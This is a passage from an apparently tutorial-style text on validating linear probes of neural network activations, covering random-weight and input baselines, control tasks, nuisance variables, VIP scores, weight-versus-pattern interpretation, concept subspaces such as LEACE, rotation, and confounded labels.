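SC = (1/r) Σⱼ₌₁ʳ R²(component j predicted from the factors)

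For the eight statements in the two-neuron example, the total variance is 14 and the label accounts for 4 of it, so reverse R² is 0.29. The ceiling is 11.5/14, or 0.82. The first principal component has a correlation of 0.50 with the label, so the spectral concentration is 0.25. The in-sample forward R² is 0.69.

Transfer measures whether a direction fitted under one condition, A, still works under another, B:

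transfer = Corr(X_B w_A, z_B)

The columns of X_B are centred on their own averages, so a general shift in the activations between conditions does no harm.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the measures in a simulation with known factors. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, converted each pair to 256 random cosine waves, and fed these to a two-layer network. Forward R² was close to 1 for random networks with at least about 100 neurons per layer, as it was for trained ones. With 1,024 neurons, reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for a network trained to output the two numbers with a strong penalty on its weights. Without the penalty, the trained network's reverse R² was 0.78, although its forward R² was still 1.000. A reverse R² below 1 can therefore reflect how a network was trained, even when the network has learned the factors perfectly.

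The other two measures were less reliable in wide networks. In the random network with 1,024 neurons, spectral concentration reached 0.71 and the transfer score approached that of the trained networks.

### Vision models and raw pixels

The team then applied the measures to image models. They drew the same 10,000 arrangements of people and animals in two visual styles and predicted 12 position coordinates. The table gives averages over the two styles for DINOv3-B/16, a model trained on images without labels, and for a control that uses the images themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

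| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Random weights | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 | – |
| Correlation after transfer to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 | – |

The trained network does better than the random one on every measure. On these scenes, each of the six trained transformers in the study had a reverse R² 0.145 to 0.235 higher than its random counterpart. On celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes/no attributes, trained networks reached 28–36% of the ceiling and random ones 7–11%.

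Positions are easier to read from the pixels of the shrunken images than from the trained network, and they account for a larger share of the ceiling there. DINOv3 does somewhat better when its outputs are averaged over the image, with a reverse R² of 0.28 and 47% of the ceiling. Beating the random network is therefore weak evidence that training helped, because the random network loses position information that was easy to read from the input. Transfer between styles is better evidence, although even there the random version of another model, CLIP, did almost as well as the trained one, at 0.31 against 0.34.

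On simpler images, a random network can score higher than a trained one. In 3D Shapes, a set of images of single objects, trained and random DINOv3 both had a forward R² of 0.96, but reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained network and 0.67 for the random one. Position, size and colour explain most of the variation in such images, so a random network whose activations stay close to its input gets a high score.

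The probe's penalty also affects the comparison. With the same fixed penalty for both networks, forward R² was 0.88 for the trained DINOv3 and 0.33 for the random one. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the random network's R² to 0.66. Its activations had much less variance, so the fixed penalty had restricted its probe far more. A researcher who tunes the penalty on the trained network and reuses it for the random one will overestimate how much training added.

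Kutluozen and colleagues caution that low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors but not other structure. A factor scores low if it follows a curve through activation space, is rarely active, or is confined to a direction with little variance. A low score also does not show that the network ignores the factor. In the example with 768 neurons, later layers could rely entirely on the one neuron that copies the truth label. Deception probably accounts for a small share of a language model's activity, so a low reverse R² would not be a reason to discard a deception direction.

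### Word counts and control tasks

For text, the equivalent of the pixel control is a classifier that uses only the words. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for considerations that people weigh when they assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. One of their controls was TF-IDF, which counts the words in each scenario and gives less weight to words that appear in many scenarios. Probes on all five models beat shuffled labels, but only those on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also beat TF-IDF across most layers. Shuffled labels alone would have made the results for the two smallest models look too favourable.

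An activation is computed from the input, so it can't contain more information about the label than the input does. Comparing a probe with a baseline that predicts the label directly from the input therefore tests whether the network has made the concept easier to read. The result depends on how strong the baseline is, since beating word counts is only weak evidence of this, and a second large language model reading the same text might match any probe.

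Such controls come from the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for part-of-speech probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could predict the tags only by recognizing the word. Ordinary label shuffling would give each occurrence of a word its own random tag, which no probe could predict on held-out text.

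Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers:

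| Activations (linear probe) | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network. But words are harder to identify from the second layer, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on that layer must rely more on something ELMo computed from context.

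Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. The best possible model for the control task memorizes the vocabulary and guesses the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a random model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, by contrast, had the highest control accuracy of the three, perhaps because it kept ELMo's trained word embeddings. Low selectivity is therefore a useful sign that a probe may be recognizing words, but selectivity does not measure how much of the probe's accuracy on the real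 task comes from doing so.

The same idea applies to other concepts if items such as cities or templates recur. The coin-toss labels for 40 templates were a control task of this kind. High accuracy on such labels under a random split is a sign that the real test should hold out whole items.

### Subtracting nuisance variables

A nuisance variable is a property, such as text length, that could separate the classes without involving the concept. It seems natural to measure how well such variables predict the label and subtract that from the probe's score. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried this on the problem of benchmark contamination, where a probe looks for signs that a model saw certain test questions during training. The nuisance variables were averaged word embeddings, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and the share of digits, and the probabilities that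 an unrelated language model assigned to the text. The excess at layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = BA_ℓ − BA_nuis

where BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

On WikiMIA, a popular benchmark that separates seen from unseen articles by date, the nuisance classifier reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86 without access to the model under test. Similar accuracy from a probe on that benchmark would therefore be no evidence that the model remembers the articles it has seen.

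Subtraction, however, was a poor test. Braun simulated data without contamination and tested the largest Δ over layers at the 5% level. The false positive rate was 3% with 96 nuisance columns, the same number as in the activations, but rose to 53% with 400 columns and 99% with 1,200. Extra columns make the nuisance classifier harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and the probe's apparent advantage grew. The same can happen when activations are compared with a bag-of-words baseline that has 50,000 columns.

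Braun's solution compares layers with one another, using weights w_ℓ that add up to zero:

Σ_ℓ w_ℓ (BA_ℓ − BA_nuis) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ BA_ℓ

The nuisance accuracy cancels, and the test now measures whether the classes become easier to separate in deeper layers. But surface differences can also become easier or harder to read with depth. When a set of unseen texts was split in half by a surface feature, the separability of the halves varied by up to 29 percentage points across layers in two Pythia models. Braun therefore estimated this pattern and subtracted it, but the estimate varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the permutation null. Allowing for that variation raised the p-value of the study's one interpretable significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

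It is safer to choose examples that the nuisance variables can't separate. Braun draws no conclusion when the nuisance classifier succeeds. When the concept is truth, a balanced set of examples can rule out word counts. "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" are true, and swapping the countries makes both false. The true pair and the false pair contain the same words, so any weighted sum of word counts gives them the same average score. Averaged random word vectors fail to separate the pairs for the same reason.

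Holding out whole cities from the probe's training data makes the design stronger. A network with random weights and random embeddings contains no information about whether Lyon is in France, however wide it is. If a probe of the trained network succeeds on held-out cities, it must be using information the network gained in training, though that might be a record of which names often occur together rather than a representation of truth.

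### Choosing a comparison

| Comparison | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Are the labels related to the activations at all? | Activations and labels |
| Word counts, pixels or nuisance variables | Is the concept easier to read from the activations than from the input? | The inputs |
| Control task | Could the probe succeed by recognizing words or items? | Items that recur |
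| The model's own embeddings | Do the layers make the concept easier to read? | Embedding-layer activations |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | Did training the layers help? | The weights |
| Random weights throughout | Did training help at all? | The architecture |
| Partly trained checkpoints | When in training did the concept become readable? | Saved checkpoints |

Testing against networks with random weights takes less computation than it might seem, because they need no training. Twenty such networks are enough for a test at the 5% level, which requires twenty extra passes over the inputs. For a very large model, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomizing only one block of layers, or rotating the activations at random. Rotation can test only claims about individual neurons, not whether a concept is decodable, because the directions found by the difference of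 means, a ridge probe and PLS without column scaling rotate with the activations and give exactly the same predictions.

If a model's owner supplies only activations, a researcher can't reinitialize the weights. The comparison with the input is then the most important one, and it should include word counts and any nuisance variables likely to matter in the data set. The researcher can also run a control task, which requires only new labels. If the owner supplies embedding-layer activations too, the researcher can test whether the concept is easier to read from later layers than from the embeddings. None of these tests replaces a comparison with a random network of the same architecture, so the researcher can claim that the concept is easier to read from the activations than from the chosen input features, but not that training caused the difference.

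## Deciding which neurons matter: VIP scores, weights and patterns

A direction that predicts held-out labels still has d weights, often thousands, and researchers often want to know which neurons matter to it. Chemists face a similar question when they want to know which wavelengths separate two kinds of sample, and they usually answer it with the VIP (variable importance in projection) score.

### The VIP formula

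In a PLS model, the VIP score of neuron j is

VIPⱼ = √( d × Σₐ SSₐ wⱼₐ² / Σₐ SSₐ )

where both sums run over the components a = 1, 2, …, m.

- wⱼₐ is the neuron's weight in component a. Each component's weights have length one, so wⱼₐ² is the neuron's share of that component.
- SSₐ is the part of the label's sum of squares that component a explains. Components that explain more of the label therefore count for more.
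- d is the number of neurons. Multiplying by it puts scores from wide and narrow layers on the same scale.

For the eight statements in the two-neuron example, the first component has weights (1, 0) and explains 44% of the label variance. The second has weights (0, −1) and explains another 25%, for a total of 69%. The first neuron's VIP is √(2 × 0.44/0.69), or 1.14, and the second neuron's is √(2 × 0.25/0.69), or 0.84.

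The squares of these two scores add up to 2, the number of neurons. This is always so, because the squared weights of each component add up to 1:

Σⱼ VIPⱼ² = d × Σₐ SSₐ / Σₐ SSₐ = d

Squared VIP scores therefore average exactly 1 for any data and any labels. Documentation from Eigenvector, a chemometrics software company, gives the common rule that a variable with a score close to or above 1 can be considered important. But a score above 1 only means that a neuron's squared score is above average, and unless all the scores are equal, some neurons will be above average even when the labels are random.

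### How many neurons pass on noise

If the labels are coin tosses, the neurons are independent with equal variance, and the model has one component, then each weight is a sum of activations with random signs. The weights therefore behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. About 32% of such draws lie more than one standard deviation from zero, so about 1,300 of 4,096 neurons have a VIP above 1. More examples don't lower this number, because they shrink all the chance covariances together and leave their relative sizes unchanged.

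Refitting the model to the neurons that passed doesn't help either. According to Eigenvector's documentation, some variables will always fall below the threshold when the model is rebuilt, so the rule is unsuitable for excluding variables repeatedly. On the noise above, a second round would keep about 460 of the 1,300 neurons and a third about 170. A researcher could mistake this shrinking list for progress towards the neurons that matter.

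### Thresholds from shuffled labels

A better threshold comes from shuffling the labels, refitting the model and recording the VIP scores each time. In the noise example, a given neuron's score exceeds 1.96 in 5% of shuffles, so about 205 of 4,096 neurons would still pass that threshold by chance. To keep the probability of any false selection at 5%, the researcher can record the largest score in each shuffle, as with the best of many layers, which raises the threshold to about 4.4.

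A lack of high VIP scores in this test doesn't show that the neurons are unrelated to the concept, which may be spread across the whole layer. Suppose there are 200 examples, and every neuron has a correlation of 0.3 with the label and is otherwise independent of the rest. The label is then very easy to predict, but the VIP scores all cluster around 1 and practically none reaches 1.96. Since the squared scores have to average 1, a neuron can only score high if others score low. The covariances between neurons and labels don't have this restriction, and about 99% of them would exceed the single-neuron threshold from shuffled labels.

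### Stability across resamples

The bootstrap shows how much a neuron's score depends on which examples are in the sample. In *Assessing variable importance stability using resampling strategies to enhance model interpretability*, Boccard and Rudaz (2026) collect each variable's VIP scores across bootstrap samples, once with the real labels and once with shuffled ones, and use the two distributions to compute a stability index. They report that, on simulated and real metabolomics data, this method selects more stable sets of variables than established approaches.

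The stability of VIP scores across folds should also be compared with a chance baseline, because the training sets in cross-validation overlap. If the activations are independent noise and the labels are coin tosses, about 57% of the neurons with a VIP above 1 in one training set of a five-fold split will also have a VIP above 1 in another, compared with 32% for training sets that share no examples. A researcher might mistake that 57% for partial replication, and so should compute the same overlap with shuffled labels.

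Small sets of neurons are particularly hard to find with PLS. Gromski, Muhamadali and colleagues (2015), in *A tutorial review*, list this among the method's known weaknesses in classification and say that it needs more variables to predict well. They describe a comparison of methods on patients with pneumococcal infection and healthy people. A support vector machine (SVM, a linear or nonlinear classifier that separates classes by the widest gap), used to repeatedly discard the least useful variables, selected variables better and classified more accurately than VIP-based selection.

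However, success at prediction is only one standard of importance. *Performance of some variable selection methods when multicollinearity is present* compared VIP with three other selection methods on 10,800 simulated data sets and looked for a better cutoff than 1. Its simulations imitate a factory, where process variables determine a product's quality, and a variable counts as relevant if it has a nonzero coefficient in the formula for quality. In a network, the dependence usually runs the other way, because the truth of a statement affects the activations. A neuron can then have a large coefficient in the best prediction formula without carrying any information about the concept.

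### A neuron that helps without carrying the concept

Let c be the concept and e an unrelated signal, such as text length. They are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Neuron 1 has the activation c + e, and neuron 2 has the activation e. We fit PLS with c as the label:

1. The neurons' covariances with the label are 1 and 0, so the first component has weights (1, 0) and scores c + e. These scores explain half of the label variance.
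2. PLS subtracts what the scores account for. Nothing is left of neuron 1, while neuron 2 becomes (e − c)/2 and the label becomes (c − e)/2.
3. The remainder of neuron 2 is the negative of the remaining label. The second component therefore has weights (0, −1) and explains the other half.

Together, the two components predict the label perfectly, by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1. The direction that does this is (1, −1). Each neuron has all the weight in one component, and each component explains half of the label, so

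VIP₁ = √(2 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)) = 1

VIP₂ = √(2 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 1)) = 1

Statisticians call neuron 2 a suppressor. It improves prediction, since R² drops from 1 to ½ without it, but it is independent of the concept c, so recording it alone would reveal nothing about c. It still has the same VIP score as the neuron that carries the concept.

With only one component, the scores would have been 1.41 and 0, which correctly identify neuron 1. The first component's weights are covariances with the label, so an unrelated neuron gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling error. Later components cancel noise, and neurons that help with this get higher VIP scores. Adding a component can therefore improve the predictions while making VIP a worse guide to where the concept is.

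### Weights extract a signal, patterns show where it is

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they interpreted classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the recordings, and a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A brain–computer interface needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut needs the pattern, because the filter may put large weights on places unrelated to the function in question.

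In one of their examples, only the first of two channels differs on average between the classes. LDA gives the weights (1, 2) to cancel correlated noise, so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one.

A filter can be converted to a pattern by regressing each neuron's activation on the score s = w·x. The slopes form the pattern:

a = Cov(x, s) / Var(s) = Cw / Var(s)

C is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the suppressor example, neuron 1 has variance 2, neuron 2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The direction (1, −1) gives

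Cw = (2 × 1 − 1 × 1, 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = (1, 0)

The score equals c, which has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly shows the concept in neuron 1 only.

Applying the same conversion to the eight statements turns the LDA direction, (0.78, −0.62), into a pattern along (1, 0), the difference of means. This happens for every unpenalized least-squares probe, because its scores have the same covariance with each neuron as the labels do. Converting such a probe therefore only recovers the difference of means, which can be computed directly. Other probes can give a slightly different pattern. For example, the logistic probe's weights, (0.89, −0.45), become (0.98, 0.21).

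Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels, in which a strong distracting signal partly overlapped with the signal of interest. The resulting patterns correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99, as did the plain covariances between channels and labels. Logistic regression weights correlated with it at only 0.44. A penalty that favours small weights raised this to 0.76, and one that sets many weights to zero raised it to 0.65, but neither turned the weights into patterns. A few nonzero weights can be enough to extract a signal that is present in many channels, and extracting a signal confined to one channel may require many nonzero weights.

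All the filters in that simulation also had large weights in a corner of the recording grid where the signal was absent. These weights were highly stable across repetitions and would have passed a significance test. Bootstrapping and shuffling can remove neurons that were selected by chance, but a suppressor helps on every new sample, so neither method removes it.

The pattern can also mislead. If a least-squares probe fits its training labels exactly, its scores on those examples equal the labels, so the pattern is the same as the difference of means even if the labels were random. Computing the covariance with scores on held-out examples avoids this. But even a useless direction has a pattern, and multiplying by C tilts it towards the directions in which activations vary most, so it can look meaningful. Haufe and colleagues suggest using an unbiased estimate of the probe's accuracy to judge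 whether to interpret its pattern.

### The selectivity ratio

Chemists have a measure that is closely related to the pattern. The selectivity ratio takes the PLS model's predicted labels and asks how much of each neuron's variance they account for:

SRⱼ = (variance of neuron j explained by ŷ) / (variance of neuron j left over)

If rⱼ is the correlation between neuron j and the predicted labels, this equals rⱼ²/(1 − rⱼ²). In the suppressor example, the predicted label is c, which explains half the variance of neuron 1 and none of the variance of neuron 2.

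| Measure | Neuron 1 (c + e) | Neuron 2 (e) |
|---|---|---|
| VIP, one component | 1.41 | 0 |
| VIP, two components | 1 | 1 |
| Direction that predicts c | 1 | −1 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Selectivity ratio | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the pattern, the selectivity ratio falls as a neuron's other variation grows. Suppose the concept shifts one neuron by 1 and another by 0.2, and their other variation has standard deviations of 3 and 0.2. The pattern is five times larger for the first neuron, but its selectivity ratio is only 1/9, compared with 1 for the second. The ratio depends only on correlation, so it can hide a strong effect in a noisy neuron. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, correlations between channels and labels recovered the true pattern less well (0.87) than covariances did, because the correlations dropped sharply where the distracting signal was strong, even though the signal of interest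 was just as strong there. The selectivity ratio is better for finding a neuron that indicates the concept cleanly, while the pattern is better for finding out how the concept moves the activations.

### Pattern-based concept vectors

In research on image models, a concept direction is often called a concept activation vector (CAV), and it is usually the weight vector of a linear classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose using a pattern instead:

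h = Cov(x, y) / Var(y)

With yes/no labels, this vector points along the difference of means, so calculating it requires no classifier and no choice of penalty.

The pattern also stays correct when a neuron is rescaled. If we multiply neuron 1 in the suppressor example by 10, the concept shifts the activations by (10, 0), and the pattern becomes (10, 0) too. The classifier's weights become (0.1, −1), which point almost entirely along neuron 2, even though neuron 2 doesn't carry the concept. Scaling all neurons to the same variance reduces this problem for classifiers, but Pahde and colleagues say researchers commonly skip this step.

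To test both kinds of vector against a known answer, they added concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness on X-rays of hands. They also used drawings of birds in which they could swap a single body part. The difference between the activations with and without the concept gave the true direction for each image. The pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear SVM were, in all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16 and on all three data sets. As expected, the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

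The choice between weights and patterns can change whether a model appears sensitive to a concept. A common test takes the dot product of the gradient of the model's output and the concept vector, to see whether a small step along the vector would raise the output. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional classifier that ignored the concept, so the correct sensitivity was zero. The pattern gave zero, but the SVM weights gave a positive or negative sensitivity depending on the angle of an unrelated source of noise.

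They also used the vectors to correct networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp, by retraining them with a penalty on sensitivity along the vector. In VGG16, the share of the decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54% with the best of four linear classifiers. In ResNet18, the pattern hardly changed this share, which went from 30% to 28%. It raised accuracy on images with an added timestamp from 0.54 to 0.73, but accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

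A pattern leaves out variation that is unrelated to the label, but it keeps everything that varies with the label. Suppose 90% of photographs with a car show a road, as do 10% of those without one. The difference of means is then the shift due to cars plus 0.8 times the shift due to roads, however many photographs the researcher collects. A classifier can learn from the photographs that show a car without a road, or a road without a car, and give roads less weight.

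Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found signs of this with 148 kinds of object in photographs. With more training images, logistic classifiers became more accurate but patterns did not. With 50 images per class, patterns identified the object in 80% of ordinary test images. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with random ones, accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The logistic classifiers did little better, falling from 83% to 55%, so choosing weights over patterns doesn't solve the problem at this sample size. A more reliable solution is to balance the examples, so that roads appear equally often in those with and without cars.

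### VIP depends on the axes

Unlike a chemist's wavelengths, the coordinates of an activation may have no physical meaning. Suppose a one-component PLS model of two neurons has the direction (1, 0), which gives VIP scores of 1.41 and 0. If we rotate the activation space by 45 degrees, the direction becomes (0.71, 0.71) and both VIP scores become 1. The rotation changes which neurons seem to matter, but it doesn't change the predictions, the scores of the examples or the angles between directions.

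In a transformer, apart from details of normalisation, one could rotate the running sum to which each layer adds its output, adjust the weights that write to it and read from it, and get the same outputs from the model. The VIP score for one coordinate of the sum can therefore change even though the model computes the same thing. Inside a layer, though, many networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation before that step would change the computation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recount that researchers have disagreed about whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions, and that later work argued the answer depends on the network's architecture.

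VIP also depends on the scale of each neuron. Without scaling, a neuron's weight in the first component is proportional to its correlation with the label times its standard deviation, so a neuron with a correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10 outranks one with a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Scaling every neuron to unit variance reverses the order. Neither choice is always right, so a VIP score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the scaling.

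### When VIP is worth computing

VIP is worth computing when the columns of X are units that a researcher has reason to examine individually, such as neurons that each have their own nonlinear function or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Many of its features are active on very few inputs, which makes scaling them to unit variance risky. A feature active on only one of 200 examples gets a VIP of about 1 after scaling when the other features are noise, so it helps to drop the rarest features first.

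Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, are another suitable unit. Each head produces a block of numbers, so the researcher can average the squared VIP scores within each block. This average is less noisy than a single neuron's score and, if the columns are not scaled, stays the same when the block is rotated. With 128 independent numbers per head and random labels, it would typically lie within about 0.13 of 1, so an average of 1.5 would be unusual.

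For coordinates of the running sum, reporting the direction itself is better. Even for suitable units, VIP should be reported with the pattern or the selectivity ratio if the question is where the concept appears, because a suppressor among those units can also have a high VIP score.

None of these measures shows that the model uses a neuron, because they all depend only on activations and labels. The model might also use a neuron whose pattern entry is zero. For example, a later layer might read the concept by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, as PLS does. Ablating neuron 2 would then disrupt the model's use of the concept, even though neuron 2 does not carry it.

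## Deciding whether the direction is unique and what to call it

A direction can pass every statistical check described so far and still be one of many that predict the concept equally well. Its name is also uncertain, because it comes from the labels the researcher chose, and those labels may also fit another concept.

### Several directions for one concept

Suppose three neurons have the activations c₁, c₁ + c₂ and c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are two unrelated concepts. A probe can recover c₁ perfectly from the first neuron alone, or by subtracting the third neuron's activation from the second's. The corresponding directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1), are perpendicular, and any weighted average of them also recovers c₁ perfectly.

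Real activations are rarely redundant in this exact way, so with enough data one direction would be slightly better than the rest. Researchers often have too little data to find it. For example, the logistic classifiers that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted to photographs of objects all separated their 100 training photographs perfectly. When the separation is perfect, the direction depends on the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Plain gradient descent approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes, while Adam, a popular alternative, gives noticeably different weights.

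### Four measures of a concept subspace

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measured how much of a concept lies outside the directions a method finds. They call the directions assigned to a concept its subspace, and train probes inside it and on what is left after removing it:

- **Retention** is the accuracy of a probe for the concept inside the subspace.
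- **Leakage** is the accuracy of a probe for the concept after removal.
- **Purity** is the error rate of a probe for a different concept inside the subspace.
- **Interference** is the error rate of a probe for the different concept after removal.

A subspace contains a concept if retention is high and leakage is low. It is separate from the other concept if purity is high and interference is low. Naowarat and colleagues use disjoint data sets to estimate the subspace, train the probes and test the probes.

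They applied five estimators to BERT's activations for short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. The least familiar is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to delete a concept. With two classes, LEACE measures the concept along the LDA direction and subtracts it along the difference of means. On the eight statements from the two-neuron example, it would replace each activation (a, b) with (0.8b, b).

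| Gender subspace | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| LDA | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| PCA of the class averages | 99.2% | 58.2% |
| Covariance with the labels | 99.1% | 58.6% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% |
| Random direction | 60.3% | 99.1% |

A probe on the full activations predicted gender with 99.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Removing the logistic direction lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. A second direction, perpendicular to the first, predicts gender almost as well.

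The eight statements show why the estimators differ so much in leakage. If we remove the LDA direction, (0.78, −0.62), we can still label six of the eight correctly using the perpendicular direction. If we remove the difference of means, (1, 0), only the second neuron remains, and it takes the same four values for true and false statements. A linear probe needs the class averages to differ, and the difference of means is the only direction whose removal makes them equal.

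For the same reason, LEACE's leakage is guaranteed to be zero on the data used to estimate it. This guarantee holds for any yes/no label, however many neurons carry the concept, so low leakage is no evidence that BERT keeps gender in a single direction. The guarantee does not apply to new data. LEACE left 58.6% here, and 68.5% in versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions.

The failure is worse for open-ended categories. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a speaker subspace in the speech model HuBERT from 40 people and tested it on 40 others. Probes identified the new speakers with 79.9% accuracy from the full activations, 48.9% from LEACE's subspace and 54.4% after its removal. Estimating 40 directions from 1,172 speakers reduced leakage to 39.7%. Using 500 directions reduced it to 6.9%, but purity fell from 89.0% to 30.2% because the larger subspace also held information about which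 speech sounds were being made.

Results for purity and interference also depend on the size of the subspace, so a random subspace of the same size is a necessary baseline. Removing LEACE's gender direction barely affected predictions of profession, but removing its profession subspace raised the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The first result is weak evidence that gender is separate from profession, because a single direction is unlikely to overlap noticeably with a concept that has 28 classes. A large subspace can instead carry information about a concept by chance, and 28 random directions were enough to predict gender with 95.4% accuracy.

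### What angles can show

The angle between two concept directions can depend on which directions we choose, so a right angle doesn't establish that the network represents the concepts independently, although researchers sometimes infer this. In the three-neuron example, a probe can read c₂ along (0, 0, 1) or (−1, 1, 0). Depending on the directions we choose for c₁ and c₂, the cosine between them can be 0, 0.50 or −0.71, even though each direction predicts its concept perfectly. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a subspace supports claims about a concept's geometry only if it contains the concept, so we need to check leakage as well as retention.

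The differences of means avoid this ambiguity. Increasing c₁ moves the activations along (1, 1, 0) and increasing c₂ moves them along (0, 1, 1), so the cosine between the two differences is 0.50. This cosine describes how the two concepts move the activations if the labels aren't confounded.

To compare two directions for the same concept, the correlation between their scores is more informative than their angle:

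Corr(Xw₁, Xw₂) = w₁ᵀCw₂ / √(w₁ᵀCw₁ × w₂ᵀCw₂)

C is the covariance matrix of the activations on which we compare the directions. The two perpendicular directions for c₁ have a score correlation of 1. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used the score correlation to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of truth would work on another. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations in that study had 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 100, so much of a direction's weight could lie where activations hardly vary. Weight there changes the angle between directions but hardly affects the scores.

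If the second probe predicts its own data almost perfectly, correlating with its scores is nearly the same as correlating with the labels, which makes the 98% less surprising. The measure is still useful, but C must come from the data on which the researcher wants to use the direction, because two directions can agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

Refitting on separate halves of the data shows how well the examples determine a direction. The earlier strong-signal case had 4,096 independent coordinates, 200 examples and class averages four standard deviations apart. In that case, difference-of-means directions from the two halves would have a cosine of only about 0.09 and a score correlation of about 0.33, although each would classify 72% of new examples correctly. Both the cosine and the correlation need a baseline from shuffled labels. A confound will reappear in both halves,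 so close agreement doesn't show what the direction represents.

### Rotated axes

When a method returns several components, researchers often rotate them to make them easier to name. Varimax, a common choice, looks for axes on which each word or variable has either a large weight or almost none.

Rotation leaves the predictions unchanged. If T holds the scores on the original components, β their regression coefficients and Q a rotation, the rotated scores are TQ and their coefficients are Qᵀβ. The predictions are

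(TQ)(Qᵀβ) = Tβ

because QQᵀ is the identity. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove this for held-out predictions from a least-squares refit, and the argument extends to ridge regression. It fails for penalties such as the lasso, which depend on the choice of axes.

Rotating the axes does change how much each one contributes. On the eight statements, two PLS components give predictions proportional to 5a − 4b, so both neurons contribute. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, to u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, the same expression becomes 0.71u + 6.36v, and nearly all the weight falls on v. A further rotation can put all the weight on one axis, but R² stays at 0.69 under every rotation.

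A significance test of the joint prediction therefore holds under any rotation, but it does not test any individual rotated axis. The tests for single components apply only before rotation.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki ran a simulation to see what a rotated axis represents. They built each label from two known directions, subtracting the second from the main one. They varied the angle between the two, used both real word vectors and random noise, and repeated each of the eight settings 50 times. After fitting two PLS components and rotating them, they compared the second axis with the second known direction.

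The axis aligned only weakly with the planted direction. Their average cosine was 0.04 to 0.29, depending on the setting, while two random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The axis's scores still had an average correlation of 0.19 to 0.35 with the label, and the axis was significant in 80–100% of runs under the paper's test.

No rotation could have recovered the planted pair reliably, because the label depends only on the difference between the two directions, and infinitely many pairs have the same difference. So an axis can be significant, readable and stable without matching any factor that produced the data.

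### Labels that fit more than one concept

Even a unique direction may have the wrong name. True statements tend to be more familiar than false ones, since "Paris is in France" appears in far more text than "Paris is in Poland". A researcher's deceptive prompts may be longer than the honest ones because they include a reason to lie. If the label and the confound always agree in the data, no estimator can separate them, and more data of the same kind won't help.

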